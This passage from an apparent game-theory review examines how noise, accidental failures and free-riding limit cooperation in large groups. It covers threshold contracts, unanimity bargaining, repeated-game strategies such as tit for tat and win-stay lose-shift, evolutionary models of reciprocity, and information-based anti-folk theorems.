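*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also uses a shared random signal to make simulations among more than two players end together. Its players have private information as well. For example, a country might avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. A conditional commitment lets the country disclose both only to a rival whose own commitment rules out exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that players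 without a trusted party to supply the signal could all agree to use a natural source of randomness.

### Tolerating failures without inviting free-riding

These results all concern what programs decide, but a group also has to allow for agents that decide to cooperate and then fail. A threshold rule, which requires only some of the agents to succeed, makes the group more reliable. Suppose 20 agents are producing a public good and each independently has a 1% chance of failing this way. By the binomial formula, the project succeeds 82% of the time if all 20 must succeed, and 99.9% of the time if 18 are enough.

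The threshold also changes how much each agent's work is worth. When all 20 agents must succeed, one agent's success decides the outcome if the other 19 all succeed, which happens 83% of the time. When only 18 must succeed, it decides the outcome only if exactly 17 of the other 19 succeed, which happens 1.4% of the time. Suppose the group's success is worth 100 to each agent and trying costs 20. Trying raises an agent's expected benefit by about 82 under the unanimity rule, which is well above the cost, but by only about 1.4 under the threshold rule, so a selfish agent does better under that rule by leaving the work to the others.

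| Rule and number of agents who try | Chance of success | Chance that an agent who tries is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 needed, 20 try | 82% | 83% |
| 18 needed, 20 try | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 18 needed, 19 try | 98.5% | 15% |
| 18 needed, 18 try | 83% | 84% |

One agent stops trying, and then a second does too, because the expected benefit of trying is only about 15 and the cost is 20. The remaining 18 are all needed, so each has good reason to continue, and the result is an equilibrium with two free-riders and an 83% chance of success. The free-riders use up the whole margin for accidents, which leaves the group hardly more reliable than under the unanimity rule. If trying cost 10 instead of 20, only one agent would drop out, and the project would succeed 98.5% of the time.

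A contract can require every agent to take part while still allowing for accidents. Suppose it takes effect only if all 20 agents sign, but the project can succeed with the work of only 18. If the other 19 sign, an agent that refuses ends the project and gets nothing, while one that signs can expect about 80 after costs, provided that everyone then tries. Each agent's signature is therefore pivotal, even though its work rarely will be. Requiring only 19 signatures would undermine this incentive, because an agent that expected the other 19 to sign could refuse and still benefit from a project that succeeds 98.5% of the time.

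Requiring every agent to sign is less risky than requiring every agent to succeed, because the group can ask again if a signature is lost. Asking again doesn't help if an agent will never sign. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of never signing, about 18% of groups of 20 will never start.

The contract still has to give the signatories a reason to do the work. If it excuses the first two failures, an agent can save 20 by deliberately doing nothing and calling it an accident, at an expected loss of only 1.4. The group would struggle to detect this from the project's results, because one shirker raises the project's failure rate only from 0.1% to 1.5%. Even at the higher rate, the group would go 50 rounds without a failed project almost half the time.

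A group can deter deliberate failures without knowing why each agent failed. Suppose the contract fines an agent 20 for every failure, whatever the reason. An honest agent loses 20 in effort and an average of 0.2 in fines. A shirker loses 20 in fines and another 1.4 because the project is less likely to succeed, so it does slightly worse. Agents therefore have a reason to make the effort, and the project keeps its 99.9% chance of success. The fine works only if agents respond to incentives and the group can trace each failure to the right agent.

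### Agreeing on the terms

A rule that requires every party's agreement gives each party a veto, which it can use to demand a larger share of the gains. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, analyse this problem for parties dividing a fixed sum. Before each round of talks, every party can announce the minimum share it will accept. These commitments are bargaining demands, not promises to cooperate. Each demand becomes binding with probability ρ and otherwise lapses, for example because new information gives the party an excuse to back down. One party then proposes a division. If too few accept it, the talks go to another round, and the delay harms everyone.

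Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which every party demands so much that they can agree only if at most one demand holds. Each party bets that all the others will have to back down. When three parties make demands that each hold 90% of the time, they reach agreement in only 2.8% of rounds.

An equilibrium without delay exists only if demands are reliable enough. Suppose every party demands an equal share. If some demands are likely to lapse, the proposer can keep the money this frees up, which tempts the other parties to demand more to capture some of it. If nearly all demands hold, a party that demands more will usually block the deal. Miettinen and Vanberg show that the probability ρ that a demand holds must be at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)) for n parties. This threshold is 63% for three parties, 92% for ten and 96% for twenty, so a failure rate that allows agreement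 without delay in a small group can make delay unavoidable in a larger one.

If the deal can go ahead with all but one of the parties, agreement in their model is immediate for any number of parties and any ρ. A party that demands too much risks being left out, so the parties undercut each other until nobody makes an aggressive demand.

This seems to conflict with the 20-agent contract, where dropping one signature invited free-riding, but the two cases differ in what happens to the party left out. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, that party gets nothing, so each party tries hard to be included. When the project is a public good, a party left out still benefits without contributing, so each would prefer to be left out. An all-but-one rule therefore suits a project that can deny its benefits to those who don't join. Even then, the results can be very unequal. With three parties and majority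 voting, the party that makes the proposal keeps more than two thirds of the sum and one of the others gets nothing.

### Commitments that adjust to refusals

A group producing a public good can also let each party's commitment vary with how many others refuse. *Preventing Global Catastrophes* (Matsushima, 2023) studies such rules with climate agreements in mind. Each party announces the largest contribution it would accept, and the rule sets each party's contribution at or below its own limit.

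Matsushima starts from a rule proposed by McKay and colleagues in 2015, under which everyone contributes the lowest amount that anyone has announced. The party with the lowest announcement can raise everyone's contribution by announcing more, so selfish parties have reason to offer the maximum. But this is a form of unanimity rule, so a single party that announces zero reduces every contribution to zero.

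Matsushima's alternative lowers contributions in small steps when some parties refuse. Suppose 1,000 parties each lose 5 for every unit they contribute, while everyone, including the contributor, gains 1. The rule could cut everyone's contribution by one percentage point when 1 to 100 parties offer less than the maximum, by two points for 101 to 200, and so on. If all 1,000 are cooperating and one withdraws, it gains a net 4 by not contributing but loses about 10 because the other 999 each cut their contributions by 0.01, so withdrawing leaves it worse off.

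Suppose that 150 parties irrationally refuse to contribute. There is an equilibrium in which 800 of the remaining 850 contribute 98% of the maximum and the other 50 contribute nothing. With 200 parties contributing nothing, one more withdrawal would trigger the next cut, so each of the 800 must keep contributing to prevent the others from reducing their contributions. The 50 can free-ride because none of them could reverse a cut by rejoining alone.

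Matsushima proves that a large group cannot avoid some free-riding of this kind if contributions are to stay close to what the parties offered. To keep all 850 willing parties cooperating, the rule would have to ensure that every withdrawal leaves the party that withdrew worse off. Each of the 150 refusals would then have to trigger its own cut, and in this example the cuts would total nearly half of all contributions, instead of two percentage points.

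He also proves that in large enough groups, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when everyone is rational, assuming that parties choose the higher of two limits when they are indifferent. This result does not cover the case with bad apples. The equilibrium with 800 contributors exists, but each party would prefer to be among the 50 that contribute nothing, and the theorem does not determine which parties those will be. In a repeated version, Matsushima suggests excluding parties that have refused in the past and applying the rule only to the rest, which makes cooperation the only outcome again.

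The basic model assumes that parties never silently break their commitments. Matsushima relaxes this by considering parties that offer the maximum and then do nothing. If the catastrophe is bad enough relative to the cost of preventing it, the others still have reason to cooperate as long as each party keeps its word with some positive probability. The defaulters need a different deterrent. He argues that a breach would destroy trust and delay the next round of negotiations, and that in a large group a defaulter would lose more from even a short delay than it gained.

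This argument assumes that everyone discovers a breach immediately and that breaches are deliberate. Because the delay punishes the whole group, accidental failures in a large group would trigger it in almost every round. The group would need to excuse some failures, which brings back the problem of defections disguised as accidents.

### When noise does no harm

Conditional cooperation can survive unreliable information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers two agents that cannot read each other's code and see only a number indicating how different they are. Each agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise, which each agent receives separately. This noise can make two identical agents look different to each other.

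Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and both agents set their thresholds at 1. The gap is then zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. That agent now cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. The other still has a threshold of 1 and defects 10% of the time. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other agent 3 by cooperating. The first agent therefore gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so lowering its threshold leaves it worse off by 0.1.

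The paper proves that this result holds for noise of any size, provided that the noise is spread evenly over a limited range and that cooperating gives the other agent at least twice what an agent gains by defecting. For example, if the noise ranged from 0 to 10, both agents could set their thresholds at 10 and cooperate with certainty, and an agent that lowered its threshold would face the same ratio of losses to gains.

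The shape of the noise matters. Suppose it follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other agent exactly twice what an agent gains by defecting. In any equilibrium, the two thresholds are equal and lie at or below the peak of the curve. Half of all noise values fall above the peak, so the agents can cooperate at most 50% of the time. Higher thresholds would not be an equilibrium, because an agent could defect noticeably more often while causing the other to respond only a little.

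These results cover two agents that misperceive each other but carry out their decisions correctly, and don't show what happens in larger groups. The equilibria can also be hard to reach. In a more complex game, two randomly initialised neural networks trained to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

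## Mistakes in repeated games, from two players to groups

Players who cannot make binding commitments may still cooperate if they meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past behaviour. But an accidental defection often looks the same as a deliberate one, so a response that deters cheating can also punish mistakes. How much damage this does depends on the rule the players follow, the kind of mistake and the size of the group.

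### Trembling-hand perfection

Game theorists first used trembles, or mistaken actions, to test equilibria. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, asked which equilibria would survive if every player had a tiny chance of choosing any action by mistake. For example, two partners can each join a project or stay out, and the project succeeds only if both join. The table gives one partner's payoffs.

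| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **You join** | 1 | 0 |
| **You stay out** | 0 | 0 |

If both join, neither gains by leaving, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both staying out is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who joins alone still gets 0. But if the other player intends to stay out and joins by accident with probability ε, joining earns ε on average and staying out earns 0, so joining is better however small ε is. The equilibrium in which both stay out therefore fails Selten's test. The equilibrium in which both join passes, because joining still earns 1 − ε on average if the other player stays out by accident with probability ε.

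The test for trembling-hand perfection uses versions of the game in which every player must choose every action with at least some small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these versions as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* argues that an equilibrium that fails this test cannot be a good prediction under any theory in which mistakes are improbable but possible.

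Passing the test is much less informative for large groups. Selten holds the number of players fixed and lets the noise rate shrink to zero, whereas the problem for a large group is that the noise rate stays fixed as the number of players grows. In the lowest-effort game, the equilibrium in which everyone makes the highest effort is trembling-hand perfect for any number of players, because for each group size some noise rate is low enough to keep high effort worthwhile. At a noise rate of 1%, however, high effort stops being worthwhile at 70 players. The equilibrium in which everyone makes the lowest effort also passes the test, so passing it is no reason to expect high effort.

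Selten's definition also covers only finite games. Repeated games with no fixed end instead require following particular strategies round by round to see how a mistake affects them.

### Tit for tat with slips

Two players who both use tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move, cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. If player A defects once by accident, B defects in the next round, while A cooperates because B did so last time. They then swap roles in the following round. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) notes that the pair can become locked into this alternation. Only another mistake breaks it, which may lead to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

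To find the long-run result, let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates in a given round. The other player tries to copy that move in the next round and does the opposite with probability ε, so it cooperates with probability

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

The chance of cooperation stays the same from one round to the next only when it is one half. With a noise rate of ε, each round multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so the chance of cooperation in round *t* is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. When ε is 1%, the chance is 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. When ε is 0.1%, the decline is slower, but the chance still falls to 57% by round 1,000. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each player averages 2.25 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

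This calculation assumes that slips are symmetric, so an agent that intends to defect is as likely to slip as one that intends to cooperate. Many real failures go only one way. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) gives the example of a friend who means to help you move house but forgets or has car trouble. Someone who never planned to help is unlikely to do so by accident. If slips only turn cooperation into defection, nothing restores cooperation between two tit-for-tat players once they have lost it. The chance that a player cooperates in round *t* is then (1 − ε)^t, which is 37% in round 100 and falls towards zero.

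### Three repairs

*Generous tit for tat* cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *g*. A higher *g* ends feuds sooner but punishes defection less. A player who defects once against this strategy and then cooperates again gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3). In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the defector then loses 3 (0 instead of 3). If the next round counts as much as this one, the defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. A player who defects in every round earns 5g + (1 − g) per round, which is at most 3 if *g* is at most one half, so the one-off defection sets the stricter limit.

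With *g* at one third, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before somebody forgives. That makes three defections per slip, so two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time when ε is 1%. Generosity also ends feuds that begin with a misperception, because a generous player sometimes forgives a defection whether or not it happened.

*Win-stay lose-shift*, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Suppose A defects by accident while B cooperates. A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Each slip therefore also causes three defections, which gives 97% cooperation at a noise rate of 1%. A misperception has a similar effect, since the player who misreads the other's move defects once and the pair then recovers in the same way.

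Win-stay lose-shift does badly against a player who always defects. It alternates between cooperation and defection, so the defector scores 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, while the win-stay lose-shift player averages only 0.5. But win-stay lose-shift has an advantage over tit for tat in populations where successful strategies spread. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do just as well and can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Win-stay lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators after its first accidental defection, so they don't spread.

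*Contrite tit for tat* tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against someone who has it and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player isn't. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates once and A doesn't retaliate in turn. Each mistake therefore results in only two defections, and the players cooperate about 98% of the time when ε is 1%. A player who always defects gains nothing from the strategy after the first round.

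Contrition works only if both players agree about who was at fault. Suppose A wrongly sees B defect. A retaliates and considers this justified, but B sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it. A then takes that punishment for another offence, and the two alternate defections just like ordinary tit-for-tat players.

The next table compares the four strategies. The cooperation rates are calculated from the probabilities of moving between the four possible outcomes of a round. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) describes this method for strategies that depend only on the previous round. The figure for contrition is approximate and assumes that slips are rare, and the last column ignores noise.

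| Strategy | Cooperation with a copy of itself, ε = 1% | What a bad apple averages against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 50% | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = ⅓) | 97% | 2.3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 3 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 98% | 1 |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory to test these repairs against errors in carrying out a choice. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrition restored cooperation even faster among players that had. A likely reason is that contrition stops a feud only when the player who slipped is contrite. An ordinary tit-for-tat player that slips against a contrite one answers the justified punishment with another defection, so the feud continues.

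### From pairs to groups

The harshest rule for a group is to end all cooperation after any defection. A group of *n* gets through a round without a slip with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the first breakdown comes on average in round

1 / (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

If each player has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each round (ε = 1%), the first mistake comes on average after about 50 rounds with 2 players, 10 rounds with 10 players and 1.6 rounds with 100. A group of 100 would need a noise rate of about 0.02% to average 50 rounds before its first mistake.

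Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) study group versions of the milder two-player strategies in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. They use a public goods game in which each contribution costs *c*, and the total contributed is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among the group. In *proportional tit for tat*, each player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the previous round. The two-player equation then also applies to the group average, so under symmetric noise, cooperation drifts towards one half at the same speed in a group of any size. In a group of a hundred, 57 players on average would still be cooperating in round 100, whereas the harsh rule would probably have ended all cooperation in the first or second round.

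Making this strategy more generous stops the drift, but it must be less generous in larger groups to deter defectors. Hilbe and colleagues describe a generous player by a number *s* between 0 and 1. When cooperation falls short, the other members lose on average *s* times as much as the generous player does. In a group of *n* players where all but one use this strategy and the other defects, the defector loses *s*(*n* − 1) − (*n* − 2) times as much as each generous player. With *s* at 0.8, the defector loses 40% as much in a group of four and nothing in a group of six. In a group of eight, it earns more than it would under full cooperation. A generous strategy can deter a lone defector only if *s* exceeds 1 − 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.8 for six players and 0.99 for 101.

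In the group version of win-stay lose-shift, members cooperate only if they all did the same thing in the previous round. Without noise, it is a Nash equilibrium if *r* is at least 2n/(n + 1), which is below 2 for every group size. Unlike the harsh rule, it can recover from a slip. But when a hundred members all intend the same action and ε is 1%, they all carry it out only 37% of the time. Under symmetric noise, they therefore intend to cooperate in only 37% of rounds, compared with 98% for two members. If slips only turn cooperation into defection, the figure for a hundred members is 61%, because members who intend to defect then always do so.

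Noise also weakens the incentive to follow this rule. One member's defection changes what the group does next only if all the others cooperated. For a hundred patient players with symmetric noise at 1%, *r* therefore has to be about 3.7 for the rule to be an equilibrium, compared with just under 2 without noise. For a thousand players it has to be about 960, and at 1,000 a player would get their whole contribution back even in a single round. In very large groups, then, the rule is an equilibrium only when a player would gain very little by defecting in a single round.

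### Boyd and Richerson's threshold model

In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether natural selection could produce cooperation in groups. Their reciprocators cooperate in the first round. In each later round, a reciprocator cooperates only if enough of the other *n* − 1 group members cooperated in the previous one. Reciprocators compete with players who always defect, and strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

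Even if nobody makes a mistake, reciprocators lose by cooperating in the first round and recover the loss only if their group contains enough others like them. Under the strictest threshold, they continue cooperating only if everyone else in the group cooperates. Suppose the game continues for 100 rounds after the first, and each member gains as much from a round of full cooperation as a reciprocator loses by cooperating in the first round for nothing. Reciprocity then succeeds only if the probability that a reciprocator's partners are all reciprocators exceeds 1 in 100. If a fraction *x* of the population are reciprocators and groups of *n* form at random, this probability is x^(n − 1). Reciprocators therefore need to make up just over 1% of the population when the game is played in pairs, 60% in groups of ten and 95% in groups of a hundred. The range of starting populations from which a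 strategy succeeds is its *basin of attraction*, and for strict reciprocity this basin almost disappears in large groups.

A lower threshold makes it easier to find enough partners and protects the group against slips, but it also lets some members get away with defecting. In a group of 20 where each reciprocator cooperates if at least 15 of the 19 others did, the group can absorb four defections in a round. Up to four members can therefore defect every time without causing anyone else to stop cooperating. The table shows how these defectors use up the group's tolerance for slips when ε is 1%.

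| Members who always defect | Average number of rounds until cooperation breaks down |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 700,000 |
| 1 | about 29,000 |
| 2 | about 1,400 |
| 3 | 81 |
| 4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | breaks down at once |

Under a threshold that requires all 19 others to cooperate, the group would break down after 5.5 rounds on average, even without defectors. A lenient group is extremely robust at first, but selection favours defectors until the group is about as fragile as a strict one.

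Henrich and Boyd summarise the 1988 result as showing that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related. They consider it virtually impossible for reciprocity and kinship alone to produce or maintain cooperation in groups of 100 or 1,000. Errors lower the limit further. *Reciprocity*, a review of behavioural strategies, cites calculations by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which an error rate of 2% makes reciprocity unlikely to evolve even in groups of four. At that rate, a group of four that required full cooperation would break down after about 13 rounds.

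*On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of reciprocator, modelled on how people behaved in an experiment. These players consider their own previous move as well as those of others. They could coexist with unconditional cooperators and defectors in groups of up to four, but the basin of attraction for this mixture shrank as the groups grew.

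### Replies to the model

One reply is that cooperation can be partial. In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) let players vary how much they contribute. In a talk on this work, *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa described reciprocators who continuously adjust their contributions to the other members' average. This adjustment greatly enlarged the reciprocators' basin of attraction, even in randomly formed groups of more than 100.

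The benefit is a slower response to defectors. In a group with 99 such reciprocators and one defector, each reciprocator sees that the others contributed about 1% less than it did on average, and cuts its next contribution by that amount. Contributions fall to 36% of their starting level after 100 rounds, whereas under a strict threshold they would stop after the first. Accidental failures also erode contributions gradually. If one member of a hundred misses a contribution, the group's average falls by 1% and stays there, because nothing in the rule restores it. Graded reciprocity therefore delays the loss, but preventing it still requires some generosity.

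Takezawa and Price also found that graded reciprocators could realistically invade a population of defectors only if cooperation was nearly as efficient as the model allowed, with each contributor getting back almost as much as it put in. They conclude that graded reciprocity evolves more easily in large groups than the all-or-nothing kind only under unusual circumstances. *Super-Additive Cooperation* finds that when contributions can vary continuously, a strategy called ambiguous reciprocity, which most models rule out, completely undermines cooperation in repeated interactions. Competition between groups may help. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, simulated groups that sometimes came into conflict and found that conditional strategies could then stabilise graded cooperation, even under strong selection within groups. But *Super-Additive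 Cooperation* finds such competition unreliable on its own, partly because groups tend to become too similar for selection between them to have much effect.

Another reply is that reciprocators cluster in groups more than earlier models assumed. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, point out that those models, including Boyd's own, treated each group member as a separate draw from the population. In real populations, if two members of a group share a gene by common descent, a third is more likely to share it too, so more groups reach the threshold than those models predict.

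Their rule gives the relatedness *R* that reciprocators need to spread when they are rare. If they require a fraction θ of the group to cooperate, and the game lasts *T* rounds, then

R ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / (ln((T − 1)b) − ln(1 − θ))

where *b* is a cooperator's gain per round in a group that just meets the threshold, divided by what it loses by cooperating alone. Take 100 rounds and let *b* be 1. A threshold of 10% needs a relatedness of only about 2%, whereas a threshold of 80% needs about 26%, slightly more than that of half-siblings. As θ approaches 100%, so does *R*. For small thresholds and long games, the formula is close to θ/ln T, so doubling the length of the game makes little difference.

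The model does not include mistakes. In it, the strategies that spread most easily also tolerate the most defectors. Boyd and colleagues expect these strategies to end up in a stable mixture in which most group members contribute nothing, and compare this to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They think contingent punishment better explains cases in which nearly everyone takes part, such as warfare among the Turkana, because a modest number of punishers can give everyone else a reason to cooperate.

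In Henrich and Boyd's model of such a system, members can punish individual defectors by giving up some of their own payoff, so one mistake doesn't make the others stop cooperating. When everyone intends to cooperate, punishers only punish those who defect by mistake. In a group of 100 with a 1% error rate, each punisher therefore punishes about one member per round. Members who cooperate but never punish avoid this loss, which could gradually undermine the system. In the model, a weak tendency to copy common behaviour is enough to prevent that. If being punished by one member reduces a payoff three times as much as punishing does, members need to give only about 0.3% of the weight to copying the majority when deciding whom to imitate, and can give the rest to copying successful members.

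Eriksson and Lindgren (2004), in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, question the assumption that new strategies appear only rarely. They simulated groups of up to ten players, with every possible threshold for cooperating, from unconditional cooperation to unconditional defection. In the limit of extremely rare mutations, the average payoff approaches that of universal defection as groups grow. But at some payoffs, the population returns to this equilibrium so slowly that new mutations arrive first. Cooperation can then stay high, or collapse briefly and recover in cycles. These effects mattered more in larger groups, where a mutation rate of one in ten million was enough to produce them. Depending on the payoffs, larger groups could cooperate either more or less than smaller ones.

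The randomness in these simulations comes from changes of strategy between generations, and players make no mistakes during a game. All players except unconditional defectors start by cooperating, and those dissatisfied with the number of cooperators drop out until nobody else wants to. The number of cooperators can therefore fall but never rise within a game, so a mistake could reduce cooperation for the rest of the game. Eriksson and Lindgren mention that their model can also be read as a single round in which the players first negotiate binding contracts. Mistakes would then do less harm, because the players would already be committed and couldn't respond to a failure by withdrawing.

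### What carries over to designed agents

Much of this debate is about whether reciprocators could spread from a small minority. A developer who builds a whole team of agents can skip that stage by giving them all the same rule. In Boyd and colleagues' terms, copies of one program that work only with each other have a relatedness of 1, so even a strict reciprocator's partners all use the same rule. Henrich and Boyd's limit of about ten members therefore doesn't apply to such a team.

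The effects of slips do apply, because they follow from the rule, however the agents acquired it. If a hundred agents each stop cooperating after any defection, cooperation will still break down after 1.6 rounds on average when ε is 1%. Designers can choose a better repair than evolution might have produced, but they need to know what kind of error to expect. Contrition suits agents that can reliably recognise their own slips, while generosity is safer if they often misread each other.

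Selection matters again when different owners supply the agents and can replace them with more profitable ones. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, populations of strategies spent more than 20% of their time close to win-stay lose-shift when groups had fewer than five members, but only 12% when groups had seven. Defectors and strategies that take more than their share became more common in the larger groups. A designer could still install win-stay lose-shift in a larger group, but it might not last. Such simulations cover only small groups and the strategies that the modellers allow, so unlike theorems on monitoring and patience, they cannot rule out better rules.

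An owner who controls only one agent has much less influence. Hilbe and colleagues also fixed one player's strategy and let the others adapt to it. In small groups, a reciprocating player led the others to cooperate. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy made almost no difference to what the others did, except that unconditional cooperation encouraged them to defect. Even with just two players, a good rule may not be enough if the other player learns in small steps. Mirani and McAvoy found that a selfish learner can settle on a strategy that is better than any similar one but worse than a less similar one. In their model, noise in learning or play sometimes helped by moving the learner to a better strategy.

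## Proved limits on cooperation in large groups

When one rule for cooperating fails in a large group, a better rule might still work, but some theorems about repeated games cover every possible rule. The best known is favourable to cooperation. Later results show that it may not apply to large groups, either because everyone occasionally makes mistakes or because a few players never cooperate.

### The folk theorem

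The *folk theorem* for repeated games, like the folk theorems for programs that read each other, covers almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Players can sustain such an outcome by punishing anyone who departs from it, as grim trigger does in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, if they are patient enough and learn enough about each other's past behaviour.

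Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, point out that under the folk theorem, cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game even where it would be irrational in a single round, but so can many worse outcomes. The folk theorem therefore gives little idea of what players will actually do.

The standard version fixes the number of players and then lets δ approach 1. It guarantees that some level of patience is enough for any given group, but not that this level is realistic. Sugaya and Wolitzky study players who are patient by ordinary standards but not relative to the size of their group. Suppose 1,000 players meet in random pairs each round and δ is 0.99, so the game lasts 100 rounds on average. Two players who have just met will probably never meet again, so neither has much reason to fear the other's revenge.

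### One signal for the whole group

In the public goods game from the first section, a player gives up 0.4 to cooperate. After each round, everyone learns only one bit of information, whether anyone defected. If anyone did, the group stops cooperating for good.

If players never slip, a defector saves at most 0.4 and then loses 0.6 in every later round, so a δ of 0.4 is enough to deter defection whether there are ten players or a million.

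Accidental failures weaken the threat because a large group sees one in almost every round anyway. If each player who intends to cooperate fails to do so 1% of the time and δ is 0.9, we calculate that the rule deters defection only in groups of up to 82 players. Greater patience raises this limit only to 92, even as δ approaches 1, because an accident will soon end cooperation whatever one player does.

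Sugaya and Wolitzky show that no cleverer use of the signal, such as forgiving some failures or judging several rounds together, can work for every group size. For any fixed number of rounds, the chance that one player's action changes the record of signals goes to zero as the group grows, and signals in the distant future matter too little to make up for this. With δ fixed, the number of bits the group needs per round is proportional to the number of players.

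### How much information a group needs

Signals in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model depend only on the players' individual outcomes, such as success or failure, and chance affects each outcome independently. Let X be the list of all the outcomes and Y the signal. The *mutual information* between them is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / P(y)], summed over all x and y

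The *channel capacity*, C, is the highest value this can take, however the players act. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit. If the players instead see an accurate report of whether each of 1,000 members succeeded, the capacity is 1,000 bits.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation among N players is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large, in the sense that in every equilibrium the players on average act almost as they would in a single round. Here C is the most information, in bits, that the group can gather per round. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the group can expect to gather at most C/((1 − δ)N) bits about an average member. For example, a group of 10,000 with a one-bit signal and 100 expected rounds can expect to gather at most 100 bits in total, or a hundredth of a bit per member.

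In the proof, a player's action affects the signal only through that player's outcome, so if defecting noticeably changes the probabilities of the signals, the signal must contain information about that outcome. Because the outcomes are independent, the information about each of them adds up to at most C, so the signal contains at most C/N information about the average player's outcome.

The last step comes from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, who prove that the gain from any deviation in equilibrium is at most

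√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff)

where detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The square root makes patience less powerful than it might seem. Suppose that a group reviews each player's record every 10,000 rounds. Luck alone shifts the number of recorded successes by something like 100, so the action in any one round decides the result of the review only about once in 100 times. A review with 10,000 rounds of payoffs at stake then has about the same effect on that action as a certain loss of 100 rounds' payoffs.

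These steps give an explicit but loose bound. With δ at 0.9 and a one-bit signal, the bound rules out full cooperation in the public goods game only above about 10,000 players if each slips 10% of the time, and above about 1.5 million if each slips 1% of the time. The simple rule of stopping after any defection fails in far smaller groups. The theorem shows how the need for information grows with group size, but not how large a group could cooperate in practice.

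The same limit applies even if a mediator sees every signal and privately recommends an action to each player. A group therefore cannot avoid the limit just by appointing a trusted coordinator. The coordinator would also need more information about individuals.

In some settings that information grows with the group automatically. On eBay and Airbnb, each user has a separate rating, so C/N stays roughly constant and a larger group doesn't need more patient members. Where the players see only a combined result, such as a market price, the state of a shared fishery or a team's output, C stays fixed as the group grows. The expected length of the game must then grow at least in proportion to the number of players for cooperation to remain possible.

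The theorem also limits only the average player's incentives, so a group can still motivate a few important members. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a game with one seller, who chooses between high and low quality, and any number of buyers. Only the seller could gain by departing from the best outcome, so monitoring the seller is enough. If everyone slips 1% of the time and δ is at least 0.51, the players can get about 99% of the full value however many buyers there are.

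### Random auditing

Under *random auditing*, a group checks each player with a fixed probability per round, rather than observing everyone every round, and publishes what it finds. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem showing that cooperation is possible under this system when (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is small. This condition differs from the one for impossibility only by the factor log(N), which grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand players to about 14 for a million.

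With auditing, C is roughly the number of players that the group checks per round, so each player's probability of being checked must be well above (1 − δ)log(N). If the game lasts 1,000 rounds on average, this threshold is 0.7% for a thousand players and 1.4% for a million. A larger group therefore needs more checks, but the share of players it must check hardly depends on its size.

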